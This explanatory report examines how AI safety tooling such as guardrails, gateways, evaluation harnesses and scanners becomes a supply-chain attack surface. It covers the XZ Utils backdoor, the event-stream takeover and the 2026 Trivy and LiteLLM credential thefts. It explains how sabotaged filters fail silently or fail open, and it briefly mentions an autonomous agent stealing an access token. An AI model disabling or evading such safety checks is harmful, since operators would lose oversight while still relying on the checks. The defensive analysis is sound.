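# Safety tools as an attack surface in AI software supply chains

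## What the safety stack is and how it depends on other people's code

Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) models use other software to keep them safe. Some of this software filters what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Some of it tests a model before release, records what the model does afterwards, or loads model files without running programs hidden in them. The *safety stack* is all of this software and everything it depends on. Much of it is open source, meaning the code is public and anyone may reuse it, and most of the companies that rely on it did not help write it.

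In a *software supply-chain attack*, the attacker tampers with outside code that the victim then installs in the normal way, often as a routine update. Security engineers know these attacks mainly as a way to steal passwords and keys. A tampered safety tool poses a further danger because it may keep running after it has stopped doing its job, while its owners go on relying on it.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the software behind an AI system into four layers. The data layer collects and cleans data, and the training layer turns the data into a model. The integration and inference layer connects the model to prompts, search, tools and filters, and delivers its answers to users. The fourth layer is a shared substrate of build systems, monitoring and other general infrastructure that supports the other three. The safety stack spans several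 of these layers. Filters belong to the inference layer, testing software sits between training and deployment, and logging belongs to the substrate.

### One request, from the user to the log

When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, the bank's application might pass the message to an *AI gateway*, a program through which an organisation sends requests to many models. The gateway holds the secret keys that give the bank access to each model provider. LiteLLM, an open-source program from the company BerriAI, is one such gateway.

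The gateway can run *guardrails*, which are checks that block or change text that breaks a rule. *Guardrails*, a page of the documentation for the LiteLLM gateway, lists four points at which they can run. A guardrail can inspect the message before the model receives it, or while the model is processing it, in which case the gateway holds back the answer until the check finishes. It can also inspect the model's answer before the customer sees it, or scan a logged copy afterwards, when it can record a violation but not stop it. A guardrail runs only when a request or a setting attached to the user's key specifies it, unless the operator has switched it on by default.

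The check usually comes from somebody else. It may be a *guardrail library*, which is code that the bank runs on its own machines, such as NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Guardrails, or it may be an outside service. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists connections to OpenAI's moderation service, to Microsoft's Presidio, which masks personal data, and to products from Palo Alto Networks and other security companies.

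The gateway then sends the message to the model. If the bank runs the model itself, it may use vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. If it rents one from a provider, the provider may add its own filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes such a filter for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The filter uses other models to check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An output guardrail can then block the answer, rewrite it or make the model try again. Cesarano and Monperrus note that these added steps can make the system customers use behave quite differently from the model tested on its own.

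Finally, the gateway writes a log entry, which can include each guardrail's name, result and running time. Many companies send these logs to Langfuse, an open-source monitoring tool that the database company ClickHouse bought in January 2026 (ClickHouse, 2026). By then, one short message has passed through code from perhaps half a dozen organisations.

### One model, from the file to the report

Other parts of the safety stack are used before customers have access to a model. Testers receive the model as a file of *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Older file formats relied on pickle, a Python method for saving data, and loading a pickle file can run any code its author put in it. Hugging Face, the company that hosts the largest public collection of models, created the Safetensors format to prevent this. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*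 (2026), the project moved in April 2026 to a foundation that also hosts PyTorch, which is used to train many models, and vLLM.

The next part of the stack is an *evaluation harness*, software that runs a set of tests on the model and scores the answers. The research group EleutherAI maintains a widely used one, lm-eval-harness, and Stanford University maintains another, HELM. Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing AI applications, including with hostile prompts. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo and continue the open-source project, and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use the tool. The deal would make a leading model developer the owner of a tool that other companies use to test models, possibly including OpenAI's.

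The harness reports scores, which the developer compares with its release thresholds. Cesarano and Monperrus count these thresholds and the choice of tests as parts of the supply chain. Changing a threshold can alter which model reaches the public, even if the models themselves stay the same.

### Packages, registries and release pipelines

Programmers assemble most software from *packages*, which are bundles of ready-made code. They install packages from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each outside package a program needs is a *dependency*. Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own, and these *transitive dependencies* are installed automatically, without the programmer choosing them. A *maintainer* is a person with the right to change or release an open-source project. Many maintainers publish through a *release pipeline*, an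 automated system that tests the code, builds the package and uploads it to the registry. The pipeline needs passwords or keys for each of these jobs. A single pipeline may hold keys to package registries, model collections and production servers, so an attacker who breaks into it gains access to all of them.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Pinning* fixes a dependency to one exact version, so that a new release is not installed without the user noticing. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A *signature* shows that the holder of a secret key approved the file. None of these shows that the code is harmless. An attacker who controls a release pipeline can give malicious code a valid signature, because the file does come from the legitimate system.

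Pinning also works only for software that users run themselves. A bank can pin its guardrail library, but it cannot pin a rented model or a guardrail service that another company runs and updates. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an operator that has adjusted its guardrails to the way one model refuses requests. If the provider replaces that model, nobody has tested the guardrails with the new one, and the operator cannot go back.

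The same researchers measured how much outside code the stack involves, using 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in their four layers and have documented use in real products. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and list 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing the dependencies further added 11,508 transitive packages with another 309 million lines, nearly four for each line in the chosen projects. The total describes a model system, since no single company necessarily runs all 48 projects. But it leaves out the transitive dependencies of components in C and C++, two languages common in fast, low-level software.

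A second study, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), looked at how often developers report security problems with this outside code. The researchers collected 312,868 developer posts about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub that appeared to concern security, most of them identified by a trained classifier. They analysed 753 by hand and found security problems with dependencies in 24.04 percent. Some developers doubted where a package came from and some had found malware in one, but most often the package was old and had known flaws. A separate, larger category, at 34.53 percent, covers software that crashes or malfunctions because its parts are incompatible. Some of those cases also involve dependencies, though many people would call them ordinary bugs.

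The figure of roughly a quarter could well differ across the full collection, because about half of the analysed posts came from Hugging Face, which supplied less than 3 percent of all the posts. The finding about old packages complicates the advice to pin versions, since pinning blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates.

### What an attacker can gain

Safety tools are attractive targets because of the access their work requires. A gateway that filters prompts and answers has to read all of them, so an attacker who controls it can read them too. The gateway also holds keys to the model providers and guardrail services. Tools that scan code before release often run inside the release pipeline, alongside its credentials. People also tend to trust security products by default and give them permissions they would refuse an unfamiliar program.

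Access can sometimes be narrower. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guardrails for AI, has customers connect LiteLLM to its service with a key that can request checks but cannot read their monitored data or change settings. Someone who stole that key would get little from it, but the gateway's keys to the model providers would still be exposed.

A successful attack can have three outcomes, and one attack may have several of them at once.

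**Attackers steal secrets.** The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, for example, sent cloud credentials and server keys to the attackers. Theft tends to leave traces because the thief has to send the secrets somewhere and then use them. Once the victim knows, the remedy is clear but laborious, because they have to replace every key the tool could reach.

An attacker's code can run on the machine before anybody has used the tool. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software), points out that common installation programs let a package run code while it installs. A transitive dependency can therefore act before the tool has started. Agents add to the problem because they may install packages mid-task that no person has reviewed or pinned.

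Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. Attackers used a flaw in the project to publish packages that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Developers noticed a problem with the package on PyPI and reported it on GitHub, and projects that depended on the package detected the mining in their own applications. Mining is hard to hide for long because it uses a lot of computing power.

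**The tool gives false results.** The filter approves text that it should block, or the harness reports a good score for a model that did badly. This outcome is the hardest to notice because the tool reports no problem most of the time even when it works. A working filter lets nearly everything through, so if it stops blocking anything, it looks as if there was nothing to block.

How long a broken filter can go unnoticed depends on how often it normally blocks something. Suppose that one message in 1,000 breaks the rules, that such messages arrive independently, and that a working filter catches them all. A service with 10,000 messages a day should then see about ten blocks a day, so a single day with none would be a clear warning. A service with 500 messages a day should average one block every two days and see none on about 61 percent of days. It would take ten days in a row without a block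 for the probability of this happening with a working filter to fall below 1 percent. If the filter still caught half of the messages it should block, the failure would take longer to notice at either service.

Ordinary monitoring does little to reveal a broken safety filter, because operators usually watch response times and error counts, and a filter that approves everything may look healthy on both. Cesarano and Monperrus write that traditional software supply chains fail with a crash or an error message, while AI supply chains "fail silently". They propose labelling every response with the exact versions of the model, prompt and guardrail settings that produced it, and watching for shifts in metrics such as the refusal rate. In April 2026 they found neither practice in mainstream software for serving models.

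LiteLLM's record of which guardrails ran supplies part of such a label. The record is good for catching mistakes, such as a guardrail that somebody forgot to switch on, but it is much less reliable if an attacker controls the gateway, because the gateway writes the record.

Safety tools can also give false results without an attacker. One of the posts that Nguyen and colleagues read reported that misspelled prompts could easily get past a detector from the security company Protect AI. They conclude that flaws in security tools create "a false sense of security". Users may not be able to tell a sabotaged filter from one that never worked well.

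### Failing open and failing closed

Every filter fails at some point, for example when a server is overloaded, so its designers have to decide what happens to a request it can't finish checking. The filter can *fail closed*, which blocks the request, or *fail open*, which lets it through.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw and warns that administrators end up believing they have a protection that is absent. It says designers choose to fail open to keep a product working and so save on administration and support. If a bank's filter fails closed, for example, an outage at the filter company also takes down the bank's chatbot. Failing open may be sensible for a chatbot that only gives out opening hours. It is much harder to defend when the filter is the main barrier against serious harm, because anyone who can overload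 the filter can then get past it.

Microsoft documents that its Azure content filter fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering" and returns the usual success code. The only sign of the failure is an error message in a separate field of the response, so a program that reads only the model's answer won't detect it. Microsoft advises customers to check that field.

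Other products leave the decision to the customer. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a commercial guardrail that fails closed by default, so the user gets an error if the gateway cannot reach it. The customer can change this so that the gateway logs the failure and lets the request continue. According to Fiddler's documentation, its guardrail by default fails closed if the gateway cannot reach the service, but fails open if the service responds and one of its internal checks does not finish. An operator who has read only about the first default could easily believe that the guardrail always fails closed.

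Even the right setting may have no effect. Fiddler warns that versions of LiteLLM before 1.91.0 accept all the settings for its guardrail but ignore some of them, including one that governs what happens on an error. The operator's configuration file looks correct, and the gateway starts normally. To check the gateway's behavior, the operator has to cut off the guardrail in a test system and see whether a request still gets through.

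## How a trusted maintainer put a backdoor in XZ Utils

Someone with the right to change a safety check can also disable it deliberately. An unusually well documented case is XZ Utils, a widely used set of open-source programs for compressing files on Linux. In February and March 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released two versions with a *backdoor*, a hidden way into the computers that run the software. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the right to make those releases, and in that time had also narrowed the project's automated testing and broken one of its security features.

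XZ Utils is not AI software, but AI systems mostly run on Linux, and many of their operators probably don't know that they depend on XZ Utils.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin, who helped design the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox, a Google researcher, pieced together what happened from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

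Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021, and by April 2022 Collin had accepted four. An account named Jigar Kumar then began posting complaints to the project's mailing list that patches took too long. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work. On 29 June 2022 Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

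Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, in Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. But they didn't rule out that Kumar and Ens were ordinary impatient users and that Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom a small team manipulated in early 2024. The malicious changes came at different times of day from Jia Tan's usual work, which could mean that a second person was using the account or that one person was in a hurry.

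Collin gave Jia Tan maintainer powers in stages. From November 2022 the project's bug reports went to both of them, and by the end of December Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan first prepared a release in March 2023. Collin still built and signed the files for that release himself, according to review notes he later published on his website, Tukaani. From version 5.4.3, Jia Tan also built and signed the release files.

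### The backdoor and its discovery

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several files to the project's test data and hid the backdoor's code in them. Testing compression software requires damaged and unusual files. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project had documented that many of its test files were made by hand, so nobody expected to be able to read them.

Version 5.6.0 followed the next day. Its download contained an altered build script that was missing from the public code repository. This script put the backdoor into the finished software. Projects often add generated files to their downloads, so the extra script was not suspicious in itself.

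The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, the software that starts and manages services, and systemd used a library from XZ Utils. The backdoor therefore reached OpenSSH through a transitive dependency, even though OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils itself. It would have let its owner run commands on a server without logging in.

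In early March, routine checks with Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, began to report errors on Red Hat's distributions at the point where the backdoor started to run. Jia Tan published a false fix as a distraction, then changed the test files to remove the real cause, and released the result as version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Later that month, the attackers used the errors from the first backdoored version to promote this second one. Several accounts urged Debian to adopt it, including one that complained that the Valgrind errors were making its tests fail and expected 5.6.1 to solve the problem.

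Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on his Debian system were using too much processor time. At first he suspected an ordinary performance problem. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

By then the two versions had spread to test releases of Debian and Fedora. *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, also lists openSUSE, Kali Linux and Arch Linux. Not every distribution that had the files was exposed. Arch, for example, does not modify OpenSSH in the way the backdoor required. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

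### How the fuzz tests lost part of their coverage

*Fuzz testing* runs a program on large numbers of random or malformed inputs to find the ones that make it crash. It suits compression software, which has to open files from untrusted sources. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests on open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers.

On 20 March 2023, two days after preparing that first release, Jia Tan changed the service's settings so that reports about XZ Utils went to Jia Tan's own address. Jia Tan could then ignore any report of a strange crash that might have exposed the backdoor. Collin approved the change, which was an ordinary request from a co-maintainer.

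In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed code that used *ifunc*, a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts, usually to pick the fastest for the processor. The backdoor later relied on ifunc to take control early. Jansen contributed nothing else to XZ Utils, and was one of the accounts that urged Debian to adopt version 5.6.1 in 2024. On 7 July 2023, about two weeks after Jansen's patches, Jia Tan had OSS-Fuzz build XZ Utils without ifunc, saying that it did not work with AddressSanitizer, a tool for finding memory errors.

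Developers often exclude code that is incompatible with a testing tool, since otherwise the tests may not run. This change was in OSS-Fuzz's settings rather than in the XZ Utils code, so a developer who read only the project's own history would have missed it. OSS-Fuzz kept testing everything else, so anyone who knew only that XZ Utils had fuzz testing would have had no reason to think the tests now covered less.

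The motive for changing the fuzzing build is uncertain. In a message to a security mailing list, *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, Bachmeyer (2024) suspected that ifunc was an excuse for the change, because the same setting also kept the backdoor out of the tested copy. Cox is more cautious and thinks the exclusion may have been innocent on its own.

The exclusion may also have done little to help the backdoor escape detection. Collin explains in his statement on the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the repository. Fuzz tests that build from the repository would therefore have missed it even with ifunc switched on. The exclusion did leave the ifunc code without fuzz testing. When version 5.6.0 came out, it crashed on the Gentoo distribution, apparently because of an ifunc bug unrelated to the backdoor. It is unknown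 whether fuzz testing would have caught that bug.

### How one full stop disabled a sandbox

The second change is easier to judge. *Landlock* is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to the computer. The xz command can use this restriction, called a *sandbox*, to limit the damage if a malicious file exploits a bug. Some systems do not support Landlock, so the build system first tries to compile a short test program that uses it, and includes the sandbox only if the test program compiles.

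In February 2024 Jia Tan replaced this test. The description of the change, which Velvindron (2024) posted to a security mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, gives a sensible reason. The old test only looked for one file, and some systems have that file without the rest of Landlock. Collin's notes confirm that the developers had discussed the need for this fix. But the new test program had a stray full stop at the start of one line, so it could never compile, and the build system would always treat Landlock as unsupported.

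In the same email discussion, sjw (2024) pointed out that the build gave no warning of this unless the person running it had explicitly required the sandbox. The default setting therefore failed open. Anyone who had required the sandbox would have seen the build fail and could have looked for the cause.

The change was easy to miss. Its stated purpose was to make a safety check more accurate, and most of it did that. Test programs also routinely fail to compile, and Claudio Bantaloukas, writing from an address at the chip designer Arm, noted that the dot merely put the test into one of its "perfectly acceptable states". The dot was also tiny. In a discussion after the disclosure, a reader named David Andersen admitted that he had looked at the change expecting something malicious and still missed it.

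Collin probably missed the sabotage too. He is listed in the records as the person who added the change to the repository, and his later review found no sign that anyone had forged such entries. If so, the sabotage got past the kind of second reviewer that security guides recommend.

Few users, if any, lost protection. The code records show that the dot was in the files for CMake, one of two systems for building XZ Utils, although Cox describes the broken test as part of the project's configure script. sjw knew of no Linux distribution that built XZ Utils with CMake, and found that the fault affected only version 5.6.1. The purpose of the change remains unclear, because Landlock protected the xz command and not the library that contained the backdoor. Cox thinks Jia Tan may have been preparing something else.

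*CMake: Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check* (Collin, 2024) removed the dot the day after the public warning. Collin wrote that the old test "never enabled" the sandbox. Anyone who built the program on a computer with Landlock and then checked for the sandbox would easily have seen the fault.

A reviewer can't assume every missing sandbox is sabotage, though. In his notes, Collin defends letting the software run without one on systems that don't support sandboxing, since it otherwise wouldn't run there at all. In October 2025, participants in a discussion at Red Hat, *Consider building with --disable-sandbox* (2025), asked whether xz could run without the sandbox when it failed to start. They had come to suspect a bug in the Linux kernel.

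### Other ways to gain a maintainer's power

Some attackers do not need to pressure the maintainer. In 2018 the npm package event-stream had about two million downloads a week, but its author no longer used it. A stranger named right9ctrl emailed and offered to maintain it. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) reproduces a comment in which the author wrote, "so I gave it to him".

According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), the new maintainer made a few harmless changes and, on 9 September 2018, added a dependency called flatmap-stream. A malicious version of flatmap-stream came out on 5 October, and projects that automatically accepted compatible updates received it. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the code was inactive almost everywhere. It was meant to steal from users of the Bitcoin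 wallet Copay who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

As with XZ Utils, the discovery was partly luck. The malicious code used an outdated function, which produced an odd warning in another program. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, another developer suspected an attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package on 26 November. By then, the malicious version had been available for about seven weeks.

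The package's author, dominictarr, defended the handover in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He said that sharing publishing rights had long been common among JavaScript programmers and that the newcomer had seemed to want to help. He also pointed out that he earned nothing from a popular package but remained responsible for it. He suggested that companies should pay maintainers or, preferably, help maintain the packages they use.

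Two weeks after the XZ Utils disclosure, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, reported an approach that looked similar. It published the warning with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails sent under different names. The senders wanted OpenJS to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but didn't name any, and asked to become maintainers even though they had done little for the project. OpenJS gave them no access. Its staff saw the same pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and told those projects' leaders and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The alert does not establish who sent the emails or whether the senders were connected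 to Jia Tan.

Other attackers steal a maintainer's account or publishing token, as in the compromises of March 2026. In his original warning about XZ Utils, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund considered whether someone had broken into the committer's system. He thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

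A malicious maintainer is harder to defend against than a thief with stolen credentials. After a theft, the honest maintainer may notice a release they did not make and can cancel the credentials. Two-factor login makes theft harder, but it does nothing against an attacker who legitimately owns the account. Provenance records are also of limited help, because Jia Tan's signatures on the bad releases were genuine. Repair takes longer too. A project that has lost a token can usually return to the last release before the theft, whereas Collin had to review the work of a colleague who had been contributing since 2021. He published his finished review two months after the disclosure.

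### Warning signs and honest newcomers

Ginn and Arasaratnam list eight warning signs of a takeover. All of them fit the XZ Utils case at least loosely, but each has innocent explanations too.

| Warning sign | In the XZ Utils case | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known people pursue the maintainer, in a friendly but persistent way | Kumar and Ens sent complaints for two months | Users get impatient when patches wait |
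| A newcomer asks to become a maintainer | Other accounts asked for a new maintainer while Jia Tan helped out | Small projects need successors |
| Other unknown accounts support the newcomer | Kumar asked why Jia Tan could not commit a patch directly | New users have no history either |
| A contribution includes files that people cannot read | Jia Tan hid code in test files | Compression software needs such files |
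| Source code is deliberately hard to understand | The altered build script disguised what it did | Build scripts are often hard to read |
| Security problems grow gradually | An early change swapped a safer printing function for an ordinary one | Programmers make small mistakes |
| Builds or releases depart from normal practice | The download held a script that the repository lacked | Many projects add generated files |
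| Somebody creates false urgency | Several accounts pressed Debian to adopt version 5.6.1 | The Valgrind errors were real |

Supporting accounts are a less clear sign of an attacker than they seem, even though few honest newcomers arrive with a group of strangers to speak for them. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the XZ Utils mailing list in the period when Jia Tan was gaining trust. Six were active only in that period, but just two pressured Collin.

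In *Beneath the Mask* (2025), Nealon, a security engineer at GitLab, tested whether contribution records could reveal an attacker, using data on XZ Utils and 19 comparable projects. Nealon first searched for people who had approved their own changes without review and found 40, about 2 percent of those who had proposed changes. Excluding long-standing contributors left four people, including Jia Tan, who had first approved a change this way ten months after starting work on the project and more than a year before the backdoor. A second search, for people who had written more than 5 percent of a project's changes but had been present for less than 20 percent of its history, also returned Jia Tan and three others.

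None of the others turned out to be an attacker. One of them, whom both searches flagged, had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Several used email addresses from established technology companies.

Nealon considers both searches useful because they return so few names. But together they flagged five honest people in 20 projects, and Nealon deliberately included the one project with a known attacker. At the same rate, searching 1,000 similar projects would flag about 250 honest people and possibly no attackers. Nealon also chose the thresholds after seeing some of the results, so the searches might do worse on an attacker who behaved differently from Jia Tan.

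Jia Tan was hard to identify as a threat because most of Jia Tan's work was good. By Nealon's figures, Jia Tan wrote roughly 500 changes to XZ Utils, about 17 percent of the total. Only eight contained parts of the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux found that most of the rest was documentation and translation, which kept Jia Tan visibly busy without attracting close review. They conclude that such behaviour often can't be distinguished from that of a keen, skilled volunteer. A maintainer who treats every keen volunteer as a suspect will lose help that the project badly needs.

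The signs are probably more useful for deciding which changes to examine than for deciding whom to trust. A project can ask every contributor, however senior, to explain each unreadable file and each reduction in testing. Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend similar rules, including a second reviewer even for maintainers' own changes, but acknowledge that their advice would not stop a persistent attacker.

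### What has changed since

Ginn and Arasaratnam call support for maintainers the main deterrent to such attacks. In their alert, they cite Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on important open-source software. Both were already funding projects when the alert was published.

Przymus and Durieux report that a long-term contributor from the Gentoo distribution became XZ Utils' second maintainer after the attack, and that the project became more active than it had been before Jia Tan arrived. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025 and was still working on the code in March 2026. OSS-Fuzz was still testing the project in May 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Fuzz introspector* (2026).

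Some of the tools around the project have changed too. Przymus and Durieux write that the developers of Autoconf, a widely used build tool, were adding syntax checks to the short test programs it compiles. They also write that CMake's developers were considering a stricter version of the kind of test that Jia Tan broke. A syntax check could show whether a test failed because the system lacked Landlock or because the program contained a stray full stop, which another person's review had missed.

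Backdoored versions of XZ Utils remained in circulation after the response. Many companies run software from *Docker images*, which are ready-made packages containing a program and the parts of Linux it needs. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found 12 Debian images with the backdoor on Docker Hub, the main public store for Docker images. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) also lists two dozen images that other people had built on top of those. The true number may be higher, because Binarly searched only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories and looked only at images derived from Debian.

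Binarly asked Debian to remove its images, but Debian left them up. According to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, Debian's reason was that they are "historical artifacts" that nobody should be using. The danger is limited because an attacker would need the backdoor's secret key and network access to a copy running OpenSSH. But at least four images built by others were still the latest version available under their names. One of them, sectools, appears to be a collection of security tools.

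## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises of March 2026

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the right to release XZ Utils. Attackers can get the same power much faster by stealing the passwords and keys of people who already have it. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP did this to several projects in under a week. It put credential-stealing code into Trivy and KICS, two security scanners, and then into LiteLLM, the AI gateway.

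TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for tampering with open-source tools and extorting the companies that used them. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes the group's method as a cycle. The group plants malicious code in a tool that programmers use, and the code steals credentials from their machines. Some of those programmers also write tools, so their credentials let the group tamper with more software.

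### Why a scanner was a good way in

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software and its configuration for known vulnerabilities. Trend Micro reports that thousands of projects run it in their release pipelines. A team might have Trivy check every new version of its program and block any with a serious flaw.

To do this, a scanner needs broad access to the build machine, which according to Trend Micro includes its memory, configuration files and *environment variables* (named values that a computer makes available to the programs it runs). Many pipelines keep their publishing passwords in environment variables, so a tampered scanner can read them using the access the pipeline's owners have already given it.

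LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline, where it could read the key for uploading new versions to PyPI. LiteLLM was a valuable target. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Machines that run an AI gateway like LiteLLM also tend to hold keys to several model providers.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the compromises to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones. About three weeks later, TeamPCP used the access that still worked. It is unclear how TeamPCP got it from the agent's operator.

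On 19 March, TeamPCP attacked Trivy. Many teams add Trivy to their pipelines through a step called trivy-action and choose its version by *tag*, a label such as a version number. Anyone with enough rights over a project can move a tag to different code. At 17:43 UTC the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, and four minutes later they published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. Teams that had chosen an old version of trivy-action by one of these tags received the malicious code, which they would have avoided by pinning to a hash.

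Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* explains that the altered scanner ran the real scan and the theft at the same time, so a team looking at its results would have seen nothing odd. Aqua revoked the compromised token that evening, but on 22 March the attackers placed two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, where they remained until early the next morning.

On 23 March, the attackers compromised KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that looks for mistakes in configuration files. They moved all 35 tags of its GitHub Action to malicious code. Checkmarx later said that the attackers had accessed its repositories with credentials from the Trivy attack.

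On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The malicious code in version 1.82.7, which appeared at 10:39 UTC, ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and its malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. Three days later the attackers did the same to a package from the communications company Telnyx, according to Akamai (2026).

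Published accounts differ on how the two LiteLLM versions got onto PyPI. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) wrote that LiteLLM's infected build system produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attacker bypassed the release pipeline and uploaded the files directly. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts cover different stages of one attack, the theft of a credential and its use. That doesn't resolve the conflict, because CloudSEK's report had said that the build system itself published the versions. LiteLLM's account is more likely to be right, because PyPI also says that a token leaked through Trivy was used to publish the releases, and because LiteLLM found no malicious code in its own repository.

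### What LiteLLM got wrong, and why its Docker users were spared

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained the failure at a public meeting. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*.

LiteLLM's whole pipeline ran in one shared environment, so a program that ran during a security scan could read credentials meant for publishing. Those credentials were stored in environment variables and worked until somebody replaced them, so the attackers could steal them and use them later. LiteLLM also had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. According to CloudSEK, the pipeline installed the scanner from the operating system's package repository and so got whatever version was current.

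Each of these weaknesses would have been less serious alone. If scanning and publishing had used separate environments, the malicious Trivy could still have run, but it would have had no access to the publishing key. If the key had expired within minutes, it would probably have been useless by the time the attackers tried it.

LiteLLM had been more careful with the software it gave to customers. Its official Docker image pins its dependencies and did not use the two malicious PyPI releases. Those releases did not affect customers who ran that image, used LiteLLM's cloud service, or installed LiteLLM from source on GitHub.

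The people at risk were those who installed LiteLLM from PyPI on 24 March without specifying a version. Some of them had not chosen LiteLLM but got it as a dependency of another tool. SOCRadar lists several AI frameworks that install it this way, including MLflow, which developers use to track and evaluate models, and Arize Phoenix, which monitors AI applications. A company could therefore have received the malicious version by installing another part of its safety stack.

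### How outsiders found the malware

A bug exposed the malware by starting new processes faster than they finished, until infected machines ran out of memory and began to crash. SOCRadar thinks it would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer, since the attackers had designed it to run silently.

Codiste's *When the Scanner Becomes the Weapon* (2026) begins its account of the discovery with a developer at FutureSearch. The developer, Callum, investigated with an AI coding assistant and then published the conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces its conclusion that version 1.82.8 was malicious and that PyPI's security team needed to know immediately.

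According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the researcher Adnan Khan was following a different lead that morning by watching TeamPCP's channel on the messaging service Telegram. One message announced another large supply-chain attack, and a second hinted at a GitHub project with more than 35,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Rami McCarthy, another researcher, worked out that the project was LiteLLM and published details of the malware within hours. PyPI meanwhile received 13 reports from worried users. No alarm at LiteLLM or security scanner is credited with the discovery in these accounts.

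Someone also seems to have tried to suppress news of the compromise. *LiteLLM Backdoor*, an unsigned web page, reports that bots posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds for this purpose. An anonymous page is weak evidence for such exact numbers. If the flood happened as described, it did not stop the news from spreading that same day.

### How long the malicious versions were available

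PyPI says that the two versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and most reports repeat that figure. But according to PyPI, the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be more than half an hour after the quarantine if LiteLLM were right.

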